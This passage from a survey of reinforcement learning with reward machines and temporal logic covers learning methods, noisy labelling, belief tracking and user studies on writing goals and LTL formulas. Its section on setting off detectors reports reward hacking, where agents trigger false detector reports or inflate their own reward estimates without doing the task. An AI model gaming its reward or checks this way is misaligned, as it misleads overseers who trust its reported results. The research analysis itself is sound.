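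Two tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, show when each method works well. In one, the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. It averaged about nine laps with counterfactual updates but only about six with sub-policies, because each sub-policy made it run to a point at full speed and overshoot. The standard algorithm on the product process was no better than random even after 30 million steps. In the other task, the robot ran past a series of points in one direction and received the main reward only at the last. With sub-policies, it reached the end in under 90 steps. Counterfactual updates were unreliable because the robot still had to reach the final point, so replaying a move for other machine states rarely produced a reward.

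The methods need fewer steps in the environment but usually more computation per step, as the average running times show:

| Setting | Product process only | Counterfactual updates | Sub-policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
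| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

Using more computing time to learn from fewer steps is worthwhile on a physical robot, where every step takes time and causes wear. The benefit is less clear in a fast simulator, because the computing time for counterfactual updates on the ten Minecraft-like tasks would have allowed nearly 40 times as many ordinary steps.

All the methods in these experiments learned from reward machines. The results therefore show that an agent benefits from reading the machine, but they don't show that it learns better from a machine than from a good hand-written dense reward.

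### Formulas the agent has not seen before

A reward machine normally describes one task, so a new task requires new training. In *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns a set of basic skills once, such as going to the coffee or going to the office, and combines them for each new formula. The agent has a table of values for each skill. To reach a place where two propositions are both true, it takes the smaller of the two skills' values for each action, and to reach a place where either is true, it takes the larger. Value iteration on the reward machine then determines which transition to aim for and which to avoid.

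In the office grid, the agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps and could then carry out four tasks near-optimally without further training. The longest task was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and finally patrol four rooms. Plain Q-learning and counterfactual updates failed to learn this task in 400,000 steps, but learning one sub-policy per transition worked. So although counterfactual updates are proven to converge, they can be too slow for very long tasks. Skill machines can take needlessly long routes because they choose the best skill for each stage separately, but further Q-learning corrected this.

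Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the combined skills always complete the task, assuming the agent can satisfy every transition's condition from every state. In a game with image observations, the learned skills were imperfect, and their errors sometimes added up to failure on the harder tasks.

DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate presented in 2025, handles new formulas with a single neural network. Software translates the formula into an automaton and finds paths through it that satisfy the formula. Each path becomes a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid, and the network learns to follow such sequences during training. The method also covers tasks that never end. In their experiments, it satisfied unseen formulas more often and in fewer steps than earlier methods. The new formulas must use propositions from training.

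### Scoring how nearly a formula holds

The methods described so far use a formula that is either true or false, so a robot that stops one metre from the office gets no credit. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with comparisons between real numbers, such as "the distance to the office is below 0.5 metres", and scores how strongly a formula holds. Each temporal operator also has a time interval, so a designer can require the robot to reach the office within 30 seconds.

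Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, argue that compulsory time limits are a nuisance for many robot tasks, since a badly chosen limit may demand more than the hardware can do. Their own language, truncated linear temporal logic, omits the limits and keeps the scores:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| *f*(*s*) < *k* | *k* − *f*(*s*) |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
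| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| G φ | the smallest score of φ at any step from now on |
| F φ | the largest score of φ at any step from now on |

A positive score means the formula holds, and a negative score means it fails. If a number *s* is 11 on one step and 5 on the next, the formula F(*s* < 10) has the score max(10 − 11, 10 − 5) = 5.

For the office robot, suppose that "at the coffee" and "at the office" mean within 0.5 metres, and that the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from any decoration. Each of these three runs gets closest to the office at its end:

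| Run | Closest to coffee | Closest to office | Closest to a decoration | Three scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3, −1.0, 0.3 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | −1.0, −1.0, 0.3 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.2 m | 1.5 m | 0.35 m | 0.3, −1.0, 0.05 | −1.0 |

The overall score is the minimum, so it reflects only the requirement that the robot is furthest from meeting. Both runs score −1.0, although only run A reached the coffee. Run B would still score −1.0 if the robot had come half a metre closer to the coffee.

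Li and colleagues consider this focus on the worst requirement an advantage, because the agent works on whatever currently limits the result. They admit that the score is sensitive to units. Measured in centimetres, the office requirement in run A would score −100 and outweigh almost anything measured in metres. Their robot's gripper position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled its scores by hand. Choosing a scale is therefore partly like choosing the weights in a weighted sum.

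Unlike most of this research, their experiments included hand-written dense rewards, whose weights they tuned. They trained a simulated three-jointed arm to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and the hand-written reward did about as well as the formula. When the arm had to visit three goals in order, the formula did considerably better. However, the researchers compared all the agents by the formula's score, which only some had been trained to maximise. A test on a real robot avoids this problem. The robot had to put bread into a toaster slot and open its gripper at the right moment. The policy trained on the formula succeeded in all ten attempts, while the one trained on the hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper.

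### SPECTRL's partial credit

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, keep the graded scores but make sure that finishing a stage always counts. Designers using their tool, SPECTRL, combine four constructs: achieve a condition, do one task and then another, do either of two tasks, and ensure that a condition holds throughout. The office task becomes

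achieve (reach coffee; reach office) ensuring (avoid decorations).

SPECTRL compiles this into a task monitor, an automaton with registers for real numbers. The monitor's state shows which stage the robot has reached, and its registers store values such as the smallest distance to a decoration so far. The policy receives the state and the register values as inputs.

A run that ends before the final stage receives the reward

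max α + 2C(*d* − D) + B.

Here α measures how close the robot is to completing its current stage, and the formula uses the best value since that stage began. *d* is the number of stages completed, D is the total number of stages, C is an upper bound on the size of α, and B is a lower bound on the reward for finishing. The middle term is large enough that a run in a later stage never scores below one in an earlier stage.

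A simplified version of the office task has two stages, with C = 5 and B = 0. Run A has completed one stage and is 1.0 short of the next, so its reward is −1.0 + 10(1 − 2) = −11. Run B has completed none and receives −1.0 + 10(0 − 2) = −21. Moving half a metre closer to the coffee would now raise run B's reward to −20.5.

The reward keeps finished runs in the same order and places them above unfinished ones. This preserves the optimal policy in a deterministic environment, but it may not in a random one. A correct ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, as in Knox's example of driving and parking. Jothimurugan and colleagues found that the reward also worked well in random environments.

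SPECTRL was tested on seven tasks for a simulated robot, with up to five places to visit in order. In five of the tasks, every run approached a 100% success rate, and in the two longest, four of five runs did. Truncated temporal logic did about as well on some of the simpler tasks but poorly on the three longest. Those three tasks require memory, and the policy trained with truncated temporal logic received only the robot's current state as input, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the difference.

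### Reward machines with signal temporal logic

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses STL formulas to detect events, including ones that depend on the recent past, and a reward machine to give the rewards. In its simplest test, an agent must pick up a key and open a door on a grid. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents trained with the reward machine averaged a reward of 0.98 and took 27 steps, while agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, on the environment's own reward averaged 0.20 and took 926.

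Each average comes from only five runs. The means and standard deviations are consistent with the baseline succeeding in one run of five on the 12-by-12 grid, all five on the 7-by-7 grid and one on the 6-by-6 grid, so its failures don't depend simply on grid size. The agents with the reward machine also saw its state, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the state from the effect of the rewards.

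A second test required a cart to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left and collected a total of around 800, although continuing to B would have earned about 3,000. The researchers added a formula that detects 300 consecutive steps on the left, beginning between steps 100 and 200, and ended the episode whenever it became true. All ten agents then learned the whole task. The designers had to know how agents get stuck before they could write this formula.

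In a driving test, the reward machine had to balance speed, safety and a preference for the right-hand lane. Changing the penalty for staying out of that lane changed how often the car used it, so the designer still had to decide how much weight to give each aim.

### Discounting and tasks without a deadline

A standard agent maximises discounted reward, not the probability of satisfying the formula. On the slippery floor described earlier, the safe route takes four more steps than the one with a 10% risk, so it has the higher return only if γ⁴ exceeds 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.974. In any finite environment, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the most reliable policy optimal for a task like this, but how close depends on probabilities the designer usually doesn't know. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the environment is deterministic, so that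 a shorter route never carries more risk.

Maximising the probability directly creates a different problem. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved that only formulas that can always be shown to be true or false within a fixed number of steps allow an algorithm to guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a limited number of steps that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Even "eventually reach the office" doesn't qualify, because there is no step by which the robot must have arrived or failed.

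For example, suppose the robot faces two doors, one leading to the office and the other to a stairwell with no way out. Each attempt to open either door succeeds with probability one in a million. A robot that keeps trying the correct door is certain to reach the office eventually, and one that keeps trying the other never will. But after 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that neither door has opened and the robot knows nothing about which to choose. A designer could allow more attempts, but the doors might be even harder to open.

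A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has only 100 attempts, even the correct door gives it about a 0.01% chance of success, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers its chances. SPECTRL's tasks have such a limit, which is 40 steps in the main experiments. Discounting has a similar effect, because a reward in the distant future adds almost nothing to the total. In both cases, the guarantee applies to a different objective from the original formula.

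Another approach is to maximise the average reward per step over unlimited time, without discounting. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) translate formulas about infinite behaviour into reward machines for this objective. An optimal policy for the average reward is then also optimal for the formula, and an agent can learn one in the limit. This is compatible with the result of Yang and colleagues because the guarantee sets no bound on how long learning takes.

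### Mistakes in the machine

These algorithms treat the reward machine as a correct statement of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines in general don't prevent an agent from finding unintended ways to maximise its reward, or from causing side effects that the designer forgot to penalise. If the office machine has no proposition for knocking over a chair, the optimal policy will knock one over whenever that saves a step, and counterfactual updates would help the robot find this shortcut sooner.

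## Connecting the symbols to what the agent observes

Even a correct reward machine gives wrong rewards if its labels are wrong. The office machine moves to u₁ whenever the labelling function outputs the coffee label, whether or not the robot has reached any coffee.

On a grid, the labelling function can be a table lookup, but with a camera it has to recognise the coffee from different angles and in different light. Other propositions are harder because people disagree about what they mean. Suppose a hospital robot must keep "the patient is comfortable" true. One nurse might go by what the patient says, and another by heart rate and facial expression. A heavily sedated patient may look comfortable but be unable to answer. The formula G *comfortable* is precise, but a better camera would not resolve the disagreement about what *comfortable* should mean.

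The designer therefore has three separate problems: choosing propositions that capture the task, detecting them from the agent's observations, and keeping the agent from setting off a detector when the event hasn't happened.

### Choosing the propositions

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give a formal condition for a good set of propositions in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The sequence of labels, together with the agent's current state, must determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. The office propositions don't meet this condition if the robot can spill its coffee and its state records only its position. A robot that fetches coffee and walks to the office produces the labels {*c*}, { }, {*o*}, and so does one that spills the coffee on the way, so no reward machine can reward the first run but not the second. The designer has to think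 of a proposition for spilling and build another detector for it.

Where the agent's state already consists of meaningful numbers, the designer can write the propositions into the formula. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, do this with a first-order extension of LTLf, in which a formula can refer to variables and not only to named true-or-false statements. For a warehouse robot, "has reached the right box" becomes

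(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

In a warehouse task, the robot must be within a distance r of the box, and the box must have the right identification number and weigh less than 10 units. The software represents each condition with a letter, translates the resulting LTLf formula into an automaton, and uses a general-purpose solver at every step to check which conditions are true. The solver replaces the labelling function, so a new task in the same warehouse needs only a new formula.

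The full logic is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every formula whether it is satisfiable. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the operators that compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next. A designer can still write "the speed is below 10", but would have to add the previous speed to the state to write "the speed never rises from one step to the next".

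Numerical conditions also help when rewards are sparse. After a failed run, a technique called hindsight experience replay can replay the run as if the place the agent reached had been its goal. Olivieri and colleagues combined this with counterfactual updates and tested it on four tasks with a simulated car in a car park, with 20 runs for each. The combination performed best or close to best on every task, and it was the only method that learned a successful policy on the hardest one.

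Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, similarly write the conditions on a reward machine's transitions as formulas over the agent's observations. They report the same results as existing reward machine methods, so their approach is more convenient but does not improve learning.

Neither approach needs labelled examples, but both need observations that a person can write conditions about, such as a warehouse robot's coordinates or a box's recorded weight. If the robot has only a camera, the designer would have to define "coffee" in terms of pixel values, which is the perception problem again. The designer still has to choose the distance r.

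### How detection errors build up

When an event is rare, many of a detector's reports of it can be false even if the detector is nearly always right. In an example from Parac and colleagues, two of the 108 squares in an office grid have coffee, and a robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, the sensor would report coffee in 198 of the 200 readings taken where there is coffee and in 106 of the 10,600 taken elsewhere. So when the sensor reports coffee, the chance that the robot is at the coffee is 198/304, or about 65%.

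A reward machine makes such errors worse because it remembers them. Suppose the coffee detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per step and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false report in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The chance of a false report reaches 50% after 69 steps. After a false report, the office machine is in u₁ and has no transition back, so it stays in the wrong state even if every later label is correct. To keep the chance of a false report below 1% over 200 steps, the detector could be wrong only about once in 20,000 steps.

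The consequences depend on which detector fails and in which direction:

| Proposition | Reported when false | Missed when true |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | The robot can earn 1 at the office without coffee | The robot has to visit the coffee again |
| Office | A robot with coffee earns 1 before delivering it | The robot has to enter the office again |
| Decoration | The episode ends with nothing | The robot breaks the decoration and can still earn 1 |

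If a detector can give fewer false alarms only by missing more events, the designer should therefore set the coffee and decoration detectors differently, because missing a coffee delays the robot but missing a decoration defeats the purpose of the prohibition.

The 87% figure was calculated as if errors were independent of one another. A camera-based detector is more likely to repeat the same error in the same situation, for instance by reporting coffee whenever a certain brown vase is in view. The error rate then depends on where the robot goes, from zero if it never passes the vase to one error per step if it stands in front of it.

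### Keeping a belief about the machine's state

When labels are uncertain, the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the reward machine might be in. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes learning with uncertain labels as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden part is the reward machine's state, because it depends on the true labels.

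The simplest method, thresholding, takes the most likely label at each step and runs the machine as usual. A second method, independent belief updating, uses the probabilities. If b(*v*) is the current belief in machine state *v* and P(σ) is the detector's probability for label σ, the new belief in state *u* is

b′(*u*) = Σ b(*v*) P(σ),

where the sum covers every pair of *v* and σ for which the machine moves from *v* to *u*.

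This formula treats every reading as new evidence. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose the robot digs on a square that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. Under the formula, its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after a second dig on the same square, and 0.97 after ten, or 1 − 0.7ᵏ after *k* digs. The correct belief is still 0.3, because either every dig on that square yields gold or none does.

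Li and colleagues' third method trains a neural network to estimate the machine's state directly from everything the agent has observed so far. The network can learn that a second dig adds nothing. Li and colleagues prove that when the agent sees only part of its environment, only this one of the three methods could always produce the correct belief, even with ideal detectors.

They compared the methods on the gold task and three harder ones. In the traffic task, the agent has to drive along a road to a package and back, sees only what is ahead, and receives a delayed penalty for running a red light. In the kitchen task, a robot has to make sure three chores are done but can't see which need doing until it enters the kitchen. In the pillar task, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar of a named colour. The networks learned from 2,000 labelled episodes per task, or 103,000 steps in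 the traffic task, 397,000 in the kitchen task and 3.7 million in the pillar task.

Over eight runs, agents with the third method did about as well as agents that saw the true labels. Agents with a general-purpose memory and no access to the reward machine made little progress on any task. The other two methods worked in some tasks but produced odd behaviour in others:

- With thresholding, the mining robot often dug on a pyrite square that it rated 60% likely to hold gold and then went straight to the depot. The driving agent often reversed through the red light, because it couldn't see the light while reversing and its estimate had no way to express doubt.
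- With independent updating, the mining robot dug repeatedly on one square. The kitchen robot often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the chores were done kept rising. In the 2022 version of this task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done from the start, and the formula raises that to 98% after ten steps outside the kitchen.

These agents learned from the true rewards, and only their estimates of the machine's state were wrong. Correct rewards during training were therefore not enough to prevent the behaviour.

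The third method needs a lot of supervision, because someone must supply the true rewards throughout training as well as the labelled episodes. The network also works for only one reward machine. In the traffic and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues kept training the network on new data from the agent, so it learned from more than the 2,000 episodes. After training, the agent can act without true labels. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as a detector for images of the traffic task. Although GPT-4o had no training for the task, estimates of the machine's state based on its output were nearly as good as those based on a purpose-trained detector. However, they tested this on only 100 recorded episodes and did not train an agent with it.

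### Learning under noise without true labels

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, doesn't need true labels because it learns the reward machine itself from noisy ones. It tracks the machine's state by independent updating. They tested it with sensors at 100%, 90% and 80% confidence, where confidence is the chance that an event has really happened when its sensor fires. A sensor with 80% confidence can still have a low error rate. If coffee is on two squares of 108, a sensor that errs on only about 0.5% of steps has 80% confidence, but it still has about a 61% chance of at least one false report in 200 steps.

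In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in each task was noisy, except in the task where the robot could fetch coffee and mail in either order, which had noise in both sensors. Agents using Prob-IRM solved both delivery tasks at every noise level, about as well as agents given a correct handwritten machine, though they took longer to learn. They also learned to visit four places in order with the sensor at 100% and 90%, but at 80% one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An earlier method that treats every label as correct learned the office tasks well without noise but did much worse with it. Prob-IRM solved all three water-world tasks at every noise level.

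With sensors that were 80% accurate, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, less well with four and badly with five. The chance of recording a successful run without a labelling error shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer, so the method has fewer error-free examples to learn from.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, each step slightly increased the belief that the robot had finished, and the software ended the episode once the belief in an end state reached 50%. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended early. A machine that represents the task correctly is therefore not always the best one to use when the labels are unreliable.

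Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers performed worst on the office and the decorations, with average F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.59. (F1 combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of events detected, and a perfect score is 1.) Neither the learned machine nor the handwritten one led to optimal behaviour with these labels, which suggests that ordinary detector errors are harder to handle than the artificial noise.

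The method still requires a reliably correct label for each episode as a success, a failure or neither. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide these labels. That is much less work than labelling every step of a coffee delivery, but it doesn't help with the comfortable patient, where the outcome is in dispute. The method also needs the sensors' error rates and an estimate of how common each event is.

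### Learning the labels from examples

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains a neural network as the labelling function, using a fixed set of recorded episodes in which every state is correctly labelled with the propositions that hold there. The agent can then train on any reward machine that uses those propositions. It computes its own rewards from the learned labels, so nobody has to supply rewards or further labels.

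For sparse tasks, the agent also uses the same recordings to learn two value functions for each proposition, one for making it true and one for making it false. It combines these functions much as skill machines do and uses the result as a potential for reward shaping.

The experiments used a grid of coloured shapes, seen as an image, and a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. On the grid, the recordings came from random moves. For the arm, the researchers steered it by hand and never touched more than one box per episode. As a comparison, they trained a network on the same recordings to predict the rewards of each whole task directly, without separate propositions. The scores are undiscounted returns under the true labels, averaged over five training runs:

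| Task | Best recorded episode | Learned propositions | Whole-task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Visit all six objects in a set order of colours | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

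The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recorded episode showed that sequence. This was possible because the network learns each proposition separately, so it needs examples of each box being lifted but not of the whole sequence. Accurate labels alone were not enough, since the arm learned nothing without the value functions.

The labels for the recordings came from a handwritten labelling function, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers point out that people could label the recordings instead, but people make mistakes and disagree, and the experiments didn't test how much that matters. For *comfortable*, the network would learn whatever definition the labellers used.

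### Learning the labels from rewards

Neural reward machines learn to label observations without labelled examples. At every step, a network outputs a probability for each symbol, and these probabilities update a belief over machine states, much as in independent updating. The belief gives a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the rewards the agent received.

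In the original version, the designer supplies the automaton. Suppose a run that ends at a certain desk earns 1 if it passed a certain counter and 0 otherwise. Given the office machine, the network can match these rewards by labelling the counter as coffee and the desk as the office. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) extended the method to learn the automaton as well. They tested it on navigation tasks where the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. Over five runs per task, it generally earned more reward than an agent with a recurrent neural network, a common form of learned memory. The advantage was clearest when the agent had to avoid certain items, probably because each violation brought an immediate negative reward. Giving the machine 30 states instead of five made little difference.

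The method was given the correct number of symbols, five, which Dewidar and Umili call unrealistic for many real settings. It also needs the environment to supply correct rewards, so it can help an agent learn from an existing reward but can't help a designer who is unable to write one. The learned symbols also have no names. Swapping "symbol 2" and "symbol 4" in both the network and the automaton would leave every predicted reward unchanged, so a person would have to work out which symbol means coffee before they could interpret the automaton.

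### Setting off the detector without the event

If an agent's rewards come from a detector, it learns to make the detector fire, and the event itself is only one way to do that. Suppose the office robot's coffee detector fires falsely on 1% of steps and γ = 0.99. The robot could wait beside the office until this happens, step inside and collect 1. The expected return of this plan is

0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ) ≈ 0.50.

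A real delivery on step *n* is worth 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than this if the delivery takes more than 70 steps. In a large building, the robot therefore gets more reward by waiting for a false report than by fetching coffee and ignoring false reports. If a brown vase causes the errors, the robot doesn't have to wait, since it can go to the vase each time.

In the robot-arm experiments of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the agent trained on whole-task rewards earned a high return according to its own reward model but almost nothing under the true labels. The agents with learned propositions avoided this failure, but they also computed their own rewards, and someone who saw only those returns could not have distinguished the two cases. The paper lists reward hacking among the method's risks and ambiguous propositions as a remaining concern.

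Prob-IRM can have a similar problem. The agent's reward at each step is the rise in its belief in success minus the rise in its belief in failure, so it can earn reward by becoming more confident without making progress. Parac and colleagues give an example in which repeated readings on one square raise the belief that the robot has coffee from 0.65 to 0.96 while it stands still. They saw little effect of this in their experiments.

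Li and colleagues removed the incentive by rewarding their agents according to the true labels during training, so a false report earned no reward. That works in a simulator, which has the true labels, but a real robot would need another way to check whether the coffee had arrived.

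## Whether people can write and check higher-level specifications

A designer with reliable labels still has to write the formula or reward machine and check that it describes the intended task. Researchers who study temporal specifications often assume that people find this easier than writing rewards. Several experiments are relevant, although most of them tested something simpler than a reward machine.

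### Goals and rewards for the same behaviour

The simplest higher-level specification is a goal, a list of facts that must be true when the task ends. It contains no numbers and does not specify any order. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared goals with reward functions. Its participants were members of the public, most of whom had never taken a course in AI, unlike the expert designers in the earlier Hungry Thirsty study, which Booth led.

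In the main study, 15 people watched videos of three simulated tasks. A robot moved a suitcase across a workspace, another stacked blocks, and a self-driving car delivered a passenger without running out of battery. For each video, participants wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour they had seen. They wrote the goal by picking from six or seven facts. They wrote the reward function by filling in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list of facts, and used value iteration to find what behaviour each reward function would produce.

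Only 18% of the goals were correct (8 of 45), compared with 47% of the reward functions (21 of 45). Rani and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their scoring somewhat favoured rewards, because they counted four reward functions as correct that also made some other behaviour optimal, but counted a goal as wrong if it was missing a fact. If those four are counted as wrong, 38% of the reward functions were correct, still about twice the percentage for goals.

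The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only in the middle of the task. When the task was to pick up the suitcase, carry it and put it down, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal. The robot could never reach such a goal, because it can't be holding the suitcase and have put it down at the same time. These participants had described the steps of the task instead of its result. Describing steps does less harm in a reward function, which can give points both for picking up the suitcase and for putting it down.

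Rani and colleagues then ran two variants to find out why goals had done so badly:

| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% of 45 | 47% of 45 |
| Videos also show when a fact becomes false | 5 | 73% of 15 | 67% of 15 |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts but not actions | 15 | 67% of 15 | 67% of 15 |

The first variant suggests that many participants could write a goal once they noticed which facts had stopped being true, though it had only five participants. The other variant is harder to interpret. The share of correct rewards was higher without actions than in the main study, yet Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions had helped people write rewards. Goals improved even more, although the change concerned the rewards. The easier choice of task or the new participants could explain both increases.

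In the main study, 13 of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify than rewards, and 11 found them more intuitive. They rated the mental demand of writing goals at 9.4 out of 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards, and took about 80% longer to write rewards. Participants preferred the format in which they made more mistakes, so a preference for one format is weak evidence that people use it correctly. Reading specifications was much easier than writing them. When another 15 people chose which of three videos matched a given specification, they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

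These results don't contradict the finding that experts often write invalid rewards. The three tasks involved no chance, and the agents could not get stuck in loops, as participant P25's agent did in Hungry Thirsty. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and expect that more complex tasks could give different results.

A language for sequences might turn the typical mistake into a correct answer. The formula

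F(*holding* ∧ F *delivered*)

requires the robot to hold the suitcase at some point and to have delivered it at that point or later. The robot can satisfy this, and mentioning the intermediate step does no harm. But a participant who wrote F(*holding* ∧ *delivered*) would be asking for the same impossible moment as before. Whether people who list steps as goals would write the correct formula remains untested.

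### Goals and ordinary robot programming

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger study with 409 participants, about a third of whom had any programming experience. Each programmed a simulated household robot for three of ten tasks, one of which was to deliver coffee to a person who might be in any room. Participants built their programs from blocks on a screen, using one of four interfaces:

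| Interface | What the user specifies | Correct programs | Average number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Steps, loops and conditions | 72% | 6.2 |
| Trigger-action | If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goals only | Goals and their priorities | 60% | 2.8 |
| Full decision process | Goals, states and actions | 51% | 8.7 |

People did significantly worse with the full decision process than with any other interface. About half of those who got it wrong had left out a state or action the robot needed. The goals-only interface included every state and action automatically, and participants wrote the shortest programs with it. Ayalew and colleagues describe performance with goals as similar to performance with the two ordinary methods, trigger-action rules and sequential programs. The difference between goals and trigger-action rules was not significant, but participants were right significantly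 more often with sequential programs than with goals.

Participants did better with goals than with trigger-action rules when there were many cases to cover, such as when a toy could be in any room, because they did not have to write a rule for each place.

Participants here also made the mistake that Rani and colleagues found. Of those who submitted incorrect goals, 34% had set a goal for each step instead of for the final outcome. Another common error, found in 20% of the incorrect programs, was a goal that made sense to a person but was wrong for the robot because of what it could observe. The robot sensed only the room it was in and stored nothing about the others, so it could detect that the kitchen was free of toys only while it was in the kitchen.

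Because even experts struggle to choose numerical rewards, Ayalew and colleagues had all participants rate their goals as high, medium or low priority, and the software converted these ratings into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. The experiment therefore supports letting software fill in the states, actions and numbers, but it doesn't show whether people write goals more accurately than rewards.

### Misreadings of temporal logic

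Goals describe only how a task ends, so they cannot require a robot to reach the coffee before the office. Temporal logic can, but people often misunderstand its operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, who wrote *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), began studying these misunderstandings after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, even though some of the audience knew the logic.

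Over two years they tested students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, most of them in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically. Most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences satisfied a formula. The shares of incorrect translations were as follows:

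| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas, which is what a designer has to do. Error rates would probably be lower for a typical set of formulas, because Greenman and colleagues had selected questions that produced many misconceptions in an earlier round. Participants also had no software to show them what their formulas meant.

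Two of the mistakes are easy to see with *r* for "the red light is on" and *b* for "the blue light is on". For each, the last column gives a sequence that satisfies the wrong formula but breaks the instruction:

| Instruction | Wrong formula | Correct formula | Sequence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | *r* → F *b* | G(*r* → F *b*) | { }, {*r*}, then { } forever |
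| Red is on in exactly one state | F(*r* ∧ X G ¬*r*) | ¬*r* U (*r* ∧ X G ¬*r*) | {*r*}, { }, {*r*}, then { } forever |

The wrong formula in the first row lacks "always", so it applies only to the first step. Red is off at that step, which makes the implication true whatever happens later. Leaving out a needed "always" was the most common error in writing formulas and occurred in 64 of the 398 answers. Suppose an office designer writes *order* → F *delivery*, intending the robot to deliver coffee whenever someone orders it. If nobody orders coffee on the first step, the robot can satisfy the formula by doing nothing all day.

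People who wrote the wrong formula in the second row seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time red is on. It can refer to any time red is on, so the formula is also true if red flashes twice and then stays off. Twelve of the 57 students made this mistake, as did three of the 11 who explained their reasoning. Greenman and colleagues saw the same assumption in four answers from researchers, in a recent robotics paper and in talks on robotics.

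"Until" causes trouble partly because the English word has more than one meaning. *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), a set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, gives the example of an instruction that a robot's motor is on until the robot reaches its destination. A listener will probably expect the motor to stop there, but the formula *on* U *destination* also allows it to keep running. A designer who wants it to stop has to write *on* U (¬*on* ∧ *destination*). In the earlier study, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who explained their reasoning also forgot that *x* U *y* requires *y* to happen, and thought that *x* could hold forever.

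### Checking a finished specification

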